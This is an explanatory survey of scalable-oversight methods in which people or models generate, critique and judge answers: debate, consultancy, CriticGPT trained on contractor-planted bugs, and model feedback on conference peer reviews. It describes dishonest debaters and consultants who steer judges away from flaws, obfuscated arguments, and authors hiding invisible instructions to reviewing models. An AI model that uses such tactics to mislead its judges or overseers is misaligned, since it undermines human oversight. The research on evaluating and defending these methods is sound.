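# People as generators and challengers in language-model debate and critique pipelines

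## Who generates, who challenges and who judges

Large language models produce text and code faster than people can check it, and some of it contains errors that readers will not notice. Some methods for catching these errors split the work among several parties. A *generator* produces the answer, text, code or idea under examination. A *challenger*, or critic, looks for faults in it. A *judge* reads the challenge and decides whether the answer is right. In most published designs, models fill the first two roles, and the judge is a person or another model. But researchers have also used people as generators and challengers, for quite different reasons.

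Most of this work belongs to *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that help people evaluate AI work they could not reliably evaluate alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Amodei and colleagues (2016) had earlier defined it as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. The two definitions overlap, but a person who lacks the skill to check an answer needs different help from one who lacks only the time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments.

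### One function, three protocols

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of these roles. A user asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path only if the file is inside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT writes a function that checks whether the full path starts with "/safedir". This check also accepts /safedir_old/passwords.txt, which is in a different directory whose name begins the same way, so the code is wrong even though it looks right. A symbolic link inside /safedir (a file that points to another file) can also get past the check.

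In a critique pipeline, the challenger receives the request and the function and writes a *critique*, a list of claimed faults. In the format that McAleese and colleagues use, each comment is attached to a quoted piece of the answer. Here the critic quotes the line with the check, explains both flaws and recommends a more robust test. The judge reads the function and the critique and decides, without anyone having to rebut the critique. This approach assumes that verifying a bug is easier than finding one, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) put it in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. For example, a reviewer who would never have thought of /safedir_old can confirm the problem in seconds.

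McAleese and colleagues have people rate a critique's *comprehensiveness* separately from its *spurious claims*. A comprehensive critique omits no clear and severe fault. A spurious claim is a reported fault that the critic has invented or that is too trivial to matter. If the critic also complained that the function never closes the file, that would be spurious, because the user asked for an open file. The ratings are separate because a critic that lists everything faintly suspicious tends to do well on comprehensiveness but leaves the judge with many spurious claims to sort through.

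In a *debate*, two parties argue for opposing answers before a judge. For example, one debater argues that a function opens only files inside /safedir, and the other argues that it can open files elsewhere, giving /safedir_old/passwords.txt as a counterexample. The first might reply that no such directory exists on this server, and the second might answer that the user ruled out every file outside /safedir, whether or not the directory exists now. The judge follows one line of argument until it reaches a claim small enough to check, in this case whether one string begins with another.

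Each debater here both generates and challenges, defending one answer and attacking its rival. Designs differ in who picks the sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) assigns one debater a true statement and the other a false one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets a proposer write its own solution and a critic agree or disagree with it, which separates the generator from the challenger. Some researchers also use "debate" for a different kind of method, in which several models discuss a question in turn and take a majority vote, with no separate judge.

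*Consultancy* removes the opponent. One party argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge can usually question that party before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate and assigned the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time. In the function example, a coin toss decides whether the consultant must argue that the function is safe. If so, the judge has to think of the look-alike directory unaided, while the consultant has an incentive to steer the discussion away from it. Researchers usually compare the protocols by *judge accuracy*, the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer.

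Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard training method in which a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. In both, one non-expert faces one expert whose word may be unreliable. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that someone who questions a chatbot about its answer is in much the same position. Elasky and colleagues object to the coin toss because a consultant that has to defend an answer it would not endorse can make the baseline artificially weak. Their consultant defends only a solution it has produced itself. A reported advantage of debate over consultancy therefore depends partly on which form of consultancy the experimenters chose.

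### Why a challenger might help, and why a person judges

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the argument for debate. It describes a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The argument depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The function shows why that might be true. A debater who falsely calls it safe needs a reply to every path anyone might try, while the opponent needs only one path that gets through. If the function is safe, a debater who claims otherwise has to name a path, and the opponent can ask the judge to try it.

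Irving and colleagues also express this idea in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. Suppose H is a judge who can carry out only quick checks. Given only a question q, the judge computes H(q). If an agent may supply an answer x, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some x passes the check. A challenger who replies with y extends this to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some x passes whatever y the challenger chooses. If q is the user's request, x is the function and y is a path, the judge need only run one function on one path. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Real agents do not play perfectly. Irving and colleagues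 call the comparison an analogy and write that whether lying is the harder task in a given setting is an empirical question.

The function is an easy case because a single counterexample settles it. Other arguments have many steps and a mistake that neither side can find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) discusses these obfuscated arguments, in which the honest debater knows or suspects that the conclusion is false but can only guess which step is wrong, and so has nothing to show the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) raises a separate worry that applies even when the verdict is correct. A debater could win the argument about the function with either the symbolic link or the look-alike directory, and being able to choose among true, winning arguments could let the debater influence what else the judge believes.

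Irving and colleagues want a person as judge because debate is meant to train systems toward human goals, and people can often assess behaviour that they could neither perform nor specify. The judge may be weaker than the debaters, provided that judging is easier than debating. Since human time is expensive, they suggest training a model to predict the human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, suggests that debate may bring a judge above some threshold of ability closer to the truth but strengthen the existing biases of a judge below it. Irving and Askell offer the threshold as an intuition and do not claim to know whether people are above it.

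### Moving the person

If a programmer writes the file-opening function and models look for flaws, the flaws will be ones that people make, by accident or on purpose, and these may differ from a model's. The programmer can also respond to the criticism. In many such designs the programmer decides which comments to accept, and so is both generator and judge.

When a person is the challenger, the model writes the function and a human reviewer critiques it. The reviewer can run the code and consult the manual, but may miss problems through inattention or lack of expertise. In a *human-model team*, the reviewer starts from a model's draft critique, keeping some comments, deleting others and adding new ones. A person can also write a *higher-order critique*, which examines earlier critiques as well as the answer. For the function, the person would check whether the complaint about /safedir_old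 is sound and whether the critic who dismissed it had a good reason.

A person who writes every function or every critique by hand limits *throughput*, the number of items a pipeline finishes per unit of time or of human labour. *Escalation*, sending only selected items to a person, eases this limit but risks selecting the wrong ones.

### Four reasons for doing it

Some experimenters use people to stand in for a future, stronger AI. In 2019, when models could not yet debate in natural language, Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters so that researchers could start learning about human judges. Michael and colleagues recruited student debaters at New York University and describe them as "serving as a proxy for future, powerful AI systems". Their design is a variant of *sandwiching*, a test described by Bowman and colleagues in which non-experts supervise a model that knows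 more than they do but less than the experts who grade the outcome. The debaters can read a story that the judge cannot see, and this extra knowledge substitutes for the better reasoning of a stronger AI.

People can stand in for AI systems only to the extent that they resemble them. Human liars have tells, such as tone of voice or the extra minutes they take to invent a plausible story, and an honest debater might win on those alone. Michael and colleagues therefore hold back each pair of speeches until both debaters have finished. People may also prefer telling the truth, so the experimenters have to order one debater to lie.

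Experimenters also use people to supply errors whose location is known. A *planted error* is a fault that a person deliberately puts into an answer. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code, and Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries meant to mislead. Planted errors are useful because much ordinary output contains no serious fault, and when a critic makes an obscure claim about it, the person rating the critique may be unable to tell whether the claim is true. A planted error gives the rater something definite to look for. However, McAleese and colleagues note that their inserted bugs do not come from the distribution of mistakes that models make by themselves.

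In a human-model team, people also remove the model's spurious claims, which is less demanding than finding faults. The reviewer of the file-opening function only has to see that the user wanted the file left open. This depends on the reviewer recognising that the bug is invented, which gets harder as the code becomes less familiar.

Finally, a person may contribute knowledge the models lack. The server's administrator may know that /safedir_old exists and what is in it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers wrote reviews of submitted papers, a chain of models commented on vague, mistaken or rude passages, and each reviewer decided what to change. The designers did not want the models to suggest new ideas, so the substance of each review had to come from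 the reviewer.

A result for one of these purposes may be of little use for another. If debates between people raise judge accuracy, that is relevant to whether future models should be trained to debate. It gives an organisation no reason to hire human debaters, because the debaters in such an experiment have read the story, and an organisation that employed an honest person who had read it could ask that person for the answer. Likewise, a critic's score on planted bugs measures how well it finds the bugs that contractors thought to plant, and a person who is good at removing spurious claims may not find anything the model missed. The value of a person's own knowledge depends on what they know that the model doesn't, and the next model could close that gap.

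### The placements

The table gives one study for each main placement. In two rows, the person who challenges also decides. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment question a chatbot and then settle on an answer themselves. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) ask critics at every level to answer the original question and give a rationale, so the last critic in the chain acts as judge.

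| Generator | Challenger | Judge | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | Model | Elasky and colleagues |
| Model, as debater | Model, as opposing debater | Person | Carro and colleagues |
| Model, with errors planted by a person | Model | Person, who rates the critiques | McAleese and colleagues |
| Model | Person, with or without a model's draft | Another person, who rates the critiques | McAleese and colleagues |
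| Model | Person, by asking questions | The same person | Bowman and colleagues |
| Model | Models, then a person who criticises their critiques | The same person | Wen and colleagues |
| Person | Models | The same person | Thakkar and colleagues |
| Person, as debater | Person, as opposing debater | Person | Michael and colleagues |

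## A person plants errors for model critics to find

McAleese and colleagues used bugs that contractors planted to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of ChatGPT's answers. The researchers call this planting *tampering*.

### From an edited line to a trained critic

A contractor starts with a request from ChatGPT's training data and the Python code ChatGPT wrote in reply. In one example, the user wants a function that makes a list of n empty lists, and ChatGPT correctly writes `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. The contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`. The new version is shorter and prints the same n empty lists. But all n entries refer to the same list, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them.

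The contractor then describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review, and runs a model critic on the altered code three times. They can submit the bug if the critic misses it at least once; otherwise, they try a trickier one. The researchers updated the critic twice during several months of data collection, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many to get past an early CriticGPT.

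The same contractor then compares four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that is the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentions the planted bug, whether it is comprehensive, whether it contains spurious claims, and how good it is overall compared with the others. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that the person who planted a bug can easily tell when a critique identifies it.

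The researchers use the overall rankings to train a *reward model*, which predicts how contractors would rank a critique. They then train the critic by reinforcement learning. The critic writes critiques, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the critic to make high-scoring critiques more likely, so the contractors' rankings influence far more critiques than the contractors could read.

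The reward model also helps select critiques after the critic is trained. A search procedure makes the critic quote and comment on more pieces of the code, collects 28 candidate critiques, and picks the one with the highest r + λh, where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted pieces, and λ is a weight that the user sets. A larger λ gives longer critiques, which catch more bugs but contain more spurious claims.

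### What a known bug adds

McAleese and colleagues measured how often two contractors agreed on which of two critiques was better. The contractors often disagreed on ordinary code that had received a low rating. They agreed much more often on code with a planted bug, where they also saw a description of the bug. The description is probably not the only reason for the higher agreement, because the planted bugs were also more severe on average, which may make the better critique more obvious. Contractors also agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

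McAleese and colleagues also trained critics using only comparisons of critiques of untampered answers. These critics did much worse on both planted bugs and ChatGPT's own bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among raters produced a worse reward model. This is the most direct evidence that tampering helps, but GPT-4 did the scoring rather than human raters, and the researchers tried only one computing budget. More data or computing might have made up for some of the disagreement.

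### Who catches the planted bugs

CriticGPT caught the most planted bugs, followed by ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic. A second contractor who reviewed the altered code caught far fewer than either model. On this code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. The contractors were experienced programmers from the pool OpenAI used for training ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues still think some people could surely beat the models.

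The one-in-three rule should have made the test harder for the models, since it removed bugs that a critic found in all three tries. But it is a weak filter. If a critic catches a bug with probability p on each independent try, the bug passes with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes in 87.5% of cases, and one that it catches 90% of the time still passes in 27%. The researchers also did not strictly enforce the rule. Even so, they found that checking against a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler to both the models and the research team.

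CriticGPT had an advantage in this test because it had trained on bugs from the same procedure. ChatGPT had no such training and still beat the contractors, so the models' lead does not depend on that training. An edited line might also stand out for a reason unrelated to the bug, such as a change of style. To test this, the researchers trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small classifiers struggled, which rules out very obvious giveaways, but larger ones did better. Even so, in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics caught the bug about 54% of the time.

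### Planted bugs and ChatGPT's own bugs

McAleese and colleagues also tested the critics on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, taken from earlier ratings in which a person had given the code a low score and pointed out a clear problem. These detected bugs are more natural than planted ones, but less severe and easier to find. When contractors critiqued both kinds of code, raters more often judged the critiques of detected bugs to be comprehensive.

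CriticGPT's lead over the contractors was smaller on the detected bugs, where raters preferred its critiques 63% of the time. Without the search procedure, it could even be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. It had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors seldom planted, since its training gave it little reason to mention them. However, ChatGPT had also received more training overall. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT found more of the detected bugs and made fewer spurious claims. What it learned from planted bugs did carry over to natural ones, though not for every type of error.

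The contractors also usually rated their own bug descriptions higher than independent raters did, and those ratings were used to train the reward model. The descriptions cover only the planted bugs and are much shorter than the model critiques, so the reward model may have learned to give higher scores to short critiques about one or two bugs. The published tests avoid this problem because no contractor rated their own critique.

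People most need help with the errors that a model makes and people miss, and neither set of bugs represents these. The contractors' bugs are not a model's mistakes, and somebody had already caught the detected bugs. The closest thing to a test used ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. The researchers ran CriticGPT on many of these answers and showed its critique to a person whenever it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This suggests that CriticGPT can find natural errors that people overlook, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so some of the difference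 may come from its choice of answers and some from raters believing it too readily.

Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors on a harder test. The researchers collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to competition programming problems, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. They suspect the critiques did not help because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. A critic that catches many planted bugs may still not help a judge make a hard choice between real answers.

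OpenAI's later work relied more on natural bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The answers it was trained on were usually short, and it could not look at other files. The newer reviewer can read a whole code repository and run the code. To see how its performance depends on computing power, the researchers tested it on issues that an earlier model had found and people had confirmed. It found more of the known issues in human-written code than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so results on human-written code may overstate how well it reviews a model's code. This test cannot show whether a new issue the reviewer reports is real. Tests with planted bugs have the same limitation, because the contractor who plants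 a bug may not know what else is wrong with the code.

### Two earlier experiments

Two years before CriticGPT, Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws to check whether model critiques helped people. They asked people to list the flaws in a summary and gave some of them eight critiques written by a model. Those who got critiques listed about 50% more flaws, but they may have accepted some that were plausible but wrong, so their longer lists might not contain more real flaws.

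The researchers therefore had contractors write some summaries that were clearly wrong but whose flaws would take a reader a long time to notice. A summary might leave out an important detail, or contradict something the passage only implied. Each writer recorded the intended flaw and later checked whether other people had found it. Those people found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without, with a margin of about 5 percentage points on each figure. The writers judged 71% of the critiques valid with help and 73% without, so the additional critiques were about as sound as the rest.

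The results for planted flaws show that the model helped people find known, serious problems. The evidence is weaker that it helped them find flaws the writers had not planned. People found an average of 0.24 valid new flaws per summary with the model's help and 0.18 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An even earlier experiment measured how long it takes people to write something that a model will get wrong. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, paid online workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, with a bonus for each valid question that a question-answering model got wrong. The workers faced much the same problem as a contractor trying to get a bug past a critic, although they didn't plant errors. Some had a writing assistant, a second model that suggested questions they could use, edit or ignore. In some settings it suggested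 answers too.

The table shows six of the twenty settings. In all four with an assistant, the workers also had a model to beat. The last column gives the score of a new model trained on that setting's questions. The test consists of difficult questions that people had written to beat an older model.

| Setting | Median time per question | Valid questions the model got wrong | Time per success | Score after training |
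|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant, no model to beat | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 11,537 s | 28.3 |
| No assistant, model to beat | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 4,863 s | 34.2 |
| Slowest assistant | 72.1 s | 5.20% | 1,776 s | 37.3 |
| Fastest assistant with a model to beat | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 988 s | 40.3 |
| Assistant with most successes | 56.3 s | 9.53% | 785 s | 35.5 |
| Assistant with least time per success | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 668 s | 36.2 |

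Some assistants slowed people down, especially those that suggested questions that were hard for the model or that it answered with low confidence. Those suggestions could still be worthwhile, because workers beat the model more often. Bartolo and colleagues report a 37% speed-up and a fivefold rise in the success rate, but in different settings. The setting in the last row comes close to both, with questions written 28% faster and a success rate about five times as high.

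The questions that most often defeated the model did not make the best training data. The fastest setting in the table had a much lower success rate than the two below it but gave the best score after training. On a broader set of question-answering tests, none of the fifteen settings in which workers used an assistant to try to beat the model did as well as having no assistant. For tampering, this means that a bug's success in getting past the current critic imperfectly predicts how much the next critic will learn from it.

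### Letting models plant the errors

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, partly because a model's bugs might be more like the mistakes that models make naturally. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematical reasoning. A "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step from a model's solution to make it wrong, and a critic then judges whether the step is correct. Both models learn from the results. If the critic spots the error, it gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

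No contractor confirms that the altered step is wrong, so the researchers test it by having another model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They keep the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. After two rounds of this game, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a benchmark of reasoning errors labelled by people, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%.

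This replaces most of what the contractor does in tampering, but it requires problems with known answers. McAleese and colleagues designed tampering for open-ended requests, which often have no such answer. The game also depended on human labels to get started. Chen and colleagues first trained both the generator and the critic on examples from PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps. After that, each round needed no new human labels.

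A compromise is to have a model plant the error and a person check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) did this for some of the five datasets in *FindTheFlaws*, which cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. They prompted models to introduce flaws into solutions, and experts reviewed the results and sometimes improved or rewrote them. Researchers can use the experts' notes on each flaw to check whether a judge who rejects a solution has found the real flaw, since a judge who only answers yes or no could be right for a bad reason. Experts don't have to invent every error this way, but they still need to understand the subject well enough to recognise one.

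Bugs that a model plants on purpose may differ from those it makes by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) therefore had coding agents add features to existing programs and kept the cases in which an agent unintentionally broke the program's tests. Training on 1,200 of these bugs gave results 2% better than training on 3,000 bugs from other datasets. The models were trained to fix bugs, not to write critiques, so the result may not carry over to critics. The method also misses bugs that the tests don't catch, which are the ones for which a critic would be most useful.

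*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) takes its examples from programmers' real mistakes. When a programmer fixes a bug, the project's history contains the code before and after the fix. Reversing the change gives an example of correct code becoming buggy, and a model trained on many such examples learns where and how to introduce similar bugs. In a variant, one model describes the change in words and a second model, which isn't told that the aim is to create a bug, makes the change. This reduces the influence of what the second model has learned about how bugs usually look. The resulting bugs resemble ones that people made, which is an improvement on bugs that a contractor invents to defeat a critic. But they are still modelled on programmers' mistakes, and only on those that somebody found and fixed.

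## A person writes and a chain of models criticises

The contractors in the tampering experiments wrote bad code on purpose. More often, people write as well as they can and models suggest improvements. Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this at ICLR 2025, where about four reviewers assessed each of 11,603 submissions. The reviewers, who are usually challengers, were the generators in this trial, and the models challenged their reviews.

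For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The feedback cited a table of Llama 2-7B results in the paper as a possible answer. The reviewer then changed the question to one about Llama 3 and a particular dataset. The paper's authors saw only the revised question.

### Five models and four tests

The chain started an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, which gave the reviewer time to fix typos. It received the paper's text and the review's summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, but not the reviewer's scores. Every model in the chain was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with different instructions at each step.

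Two *actors* each receive the paper and the review and work separately, which makes the feedback more varied. They ignore summaries, praise, typos and remarks about scores. They look for comments in which the reviewer asks for something the paper plainly contains, makes vague or unjustified claims, denies the paper's novelty without naming similar work, or attacks the authors personally. Each actor returns a list of pairs, each made up of the reviewer's exact words and one or two sentences of feedback. An actor may suggest that the reviewer overlooked something only if it is certain and can quote the passage.

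The *aggregator* receives the paper, the review and both lists, and returns a single list. If both actors commented on the same point, it keeps the better feedback. If only one did, it decides whether the feedback is essential.

The *critic* receives the paper, the review and the merged list. It checks each quotation and factual claim, corrects the errors it can and deletes the others, along with any nitpicks. In one example from its instructions, an actor advises a reviewer to name topics for a related-work section, and the critic should delete this advice because the reviewer had already named them. The critic's output is a higher-order critique because it examines the actors' criticism of the review.

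The *formatter* receives only the list. It arranges the pairs for posting and drops any that suggest no change, but may not reword them.

A language model then tests whether the feedback suggests a change instead of only praising the reviewer, addresses the reviewer and not the paper's authors, adds something to what the reviewer wrote, and is correctly formatted. If the feedback fails any of these four reliability tests, the whole chain runs again. If the new feedback also fails, the system posts nothing.

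None of these tests checks whether the feedback is true. That check is left to the critic, which is the same model as the actors and may share their mistakes. The researchers had adjusted the prompts on 50 weak reviews from the previous year until the feedback on all of them passed the tests. At the conference, more than 96% of feedback passed, which is good evidence that it had the intended form but weak evidence that it was correct.

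### What reviewers did with the feedback

Before reviewing began, Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. They selected none of the reviews in one group for feedback, half of each paper's reviews in another, and all of them in the third. This gave 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 controls. The system posted feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews. It found nothing to improve in 2,692 others, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed the tests.

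Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews by more than a few characters, compared with 9.4% of the controls. This comparison is not fully randomised, because it leaves out the selected reviews that received no feedback. But even if none of those were revised, the revision rate for the whole selected group would be 22%, more than twice the control rate.

The system made 69,836 suggestions, and reviewers adopted an estimated 12,222 of them, or about 18%. A model produced this estimate by comparing the old and new reviews, and its labels matched human labels on 92% of 222 test suggestions. Most reviewers ignored all the advice, but those who revised typically adopted about two out of three suggestions.

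The table compares the selected and control groups. For acceptance, it compares papers with at least one selected review to papers with none.

| Average outcome | Not selected | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review before authors saw it | 7 | 21 |
| Length of the authors' rebuttal | 807 words | 855 words |
| Length of the reviewer's replies | 110 words | 116 words |
| Acceptance rate | 30.8% | 32.3% |

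The effect on review length is small because most selected reviewers changed nothing. Those who revised after feedback added 80 words on average, but some of that difference may exist because reviewers who revise already differ from those who don't. For instance, people who submitted early were more likely to revise, and they may be more conscientious. Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer rebuttals and replies as a sign of greater engagement, but the revised reviews could also have asked for more, giving authors more to answer. The difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant, and selection for feedback did not significantly change reviewers' average scores.

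Two AI researchers also compared old and new versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. However, the sample contained only reviews by people who had received three or four suggestions and used more than 60% of them, a small part of the whole group. The new versions also tended to be longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which length biased people's ratings of reviews.

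### What the design buys

The system cannot edit the review, and a reviewer who thinks a suggestion is wrong can ignore it without explaining why. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs can see the feedback, which plays no part in the decision on the paper. The models' mistakes therefore do less harm than they would if the comments went straight to a judge.

The chain takes about a minute and costs about 50 cents per review, or roughly $11,000 for all the selected reviews. It runs after the reviewer has submitted, so nobody has to wait for it. The main burden is the time reviewers spend reading the feedback and revising, which the trial did not measure. It counted their edits, and they received more than 57,000 suggestions that they did not use.

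A reviewer can control a review without writing all of it. One reviewer had complained that a paper did not apply its method to visual tasks other than classification. The model-written feedback included two sample questions for the authors, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word.

### More specific is not more correct

The trial cannot show whether the revised reviews judged the papers more correctly. A reviewer who wrongly believes that a proof fails might respond to the feedback by explaining the objection in more detail. A blinded rater who had not checked the proof might then prefer the new review because it is more specific.

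Thakkar and colleagues found that the chain rarely corrected errors by pointing out passages that reviewers had missed, because the actors had to be certain and provide an exact quotation. Most of the feedback was about making vague comments more specific. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the part of the system most relevant to accuracy.

Acceptance decisions are a poor measure of correctness. In 2014, two NeurIPS committees independently judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. Planting errors in papers and checking whether reviewers find them would be a clearer test. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper. The ICLR system was not designed to catch flaws that reviewers miss, because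 it commented only on points the reviewer had already raised.

### Why reviewers ignored the advice

In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine. On average, the reviewers rated the feedback's usefulness at 4.24 on a seven-point scale, which was not significantly different from neutral. More than half said they had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial, so the survey volunteers were probably more receptive than most reviewers.

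Many reviewers found the feedback generic. One had asked for an additional experiment and explained why it was needed, then got feedback advising them to ask why the authors had not done it. The same reviewer disliked a tool that behaved "like a critic" after the draft was finished. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. The survey found no evidence that the feedback made people feel less ownership of their reviews or less accountability for them, although a sample of 51 could miss a small effect.

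The complaint about timing points to a design trade-off. Waiting until the review is finished lets the reviewer form an opinion without a model's influence. But by then the reviewer has done the hard work of understanding and judging the paper, and help with the wording may not seem worth another round of editing.

### Conferences in 2026

The closest successor to the ICLR system is REVAS, a tool that comments on reviews for ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to conferences on language processing. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) explains that reviewers can choose to paste in the weaknesses section of a draft review and receive comments on qualities such as specificity and verifiability. They get the comments before submitting, which avoids one of the ICLR reviewers' complaints. But REVAS does not have access to the paper,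 so it cannot detect whether a reviewer has overlooked something in it.

In March 2026, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. The reviews scored better after editing, but REVAS also did the scoring, and there was no control group. ACL Rolling Review plans to check whether the tool changes the number or kind of complaints authors make about reviews, which would be a more independent test.

Other conferences have applied model critics to the papers themselves. Before the ICML 2026 deadline, authors could send drafts to Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which returned comments in about 30 minutes on average. The tool processed about 4,500 papers, and only the authors saw its feedback. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports 869 survey responses. Among respondents whose papers included theory, 35.4% said the tool had found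 significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments.

These are larger changes than the ICLR reviewers usually made. Authors have much more to gain from fixing a faulty proof before submission than reviewers do from rewriting a vague complaint. However, the figures come from authors who chose to use the tool and answer the survey, and nobody compared their papers with similar papers that had not gone through it. NeurIPS (2026) and ICLR have since offered the tool to their authors.

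AAAI-26, another large AI conference, gave the models' criticism to both the authors and the people deciding on the papers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, generated one review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under $1 per paper. Their chain examines a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, writes a review, criticises it and revises it. On a benchmark of 783 flaws that a model had planted in published papers, the chain found 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Some findings from the earlier stages were missing from the final reviews. The stage that examines significance caught 53% of the planted flaws of that type, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%.

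The AI reviews contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewer. In a survey with 5,834 responses, respondents rated them above the human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and gave too much weight to minor issues. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Since every paper received an AI review, the pilot cannot show whether the reviews improved the decisions.

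In written comments, authors and committee members most often complained that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. They also objected to nitpicking, excessive length and misread equations and tables. Some worried that the reviews would mislead the people making decisions, or that relying on them would erode reviewing skills. Others rejected AI reviews because they thought peer review should depend on human effort and trust.

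Another worry was that authors would write for the model instead of improving the science. A reviewer whom Chen and colleagues interviewed pointed out that an author can hide instructions to a model in invisible text, and Ananya (2026) reports problems with the tools themselves in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Authors have a reason to fool the critic once reviewers and chairs can read its comments, but not when the feedback is private, because a falsely favourable comment that only the author sees does not help the paper get accepted.

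In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with the best human ones and found that the AI reviews were better than those by well-paid experts on every measure they constructed. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, thinks they overclaim and describes a concern that reviewing prompts could lock in whatever standards a discipline held when the prompts were written. The concern also applies to the ICLR system, in which a person writes every review but a single checklist defines what thousands of reviewers should improve.

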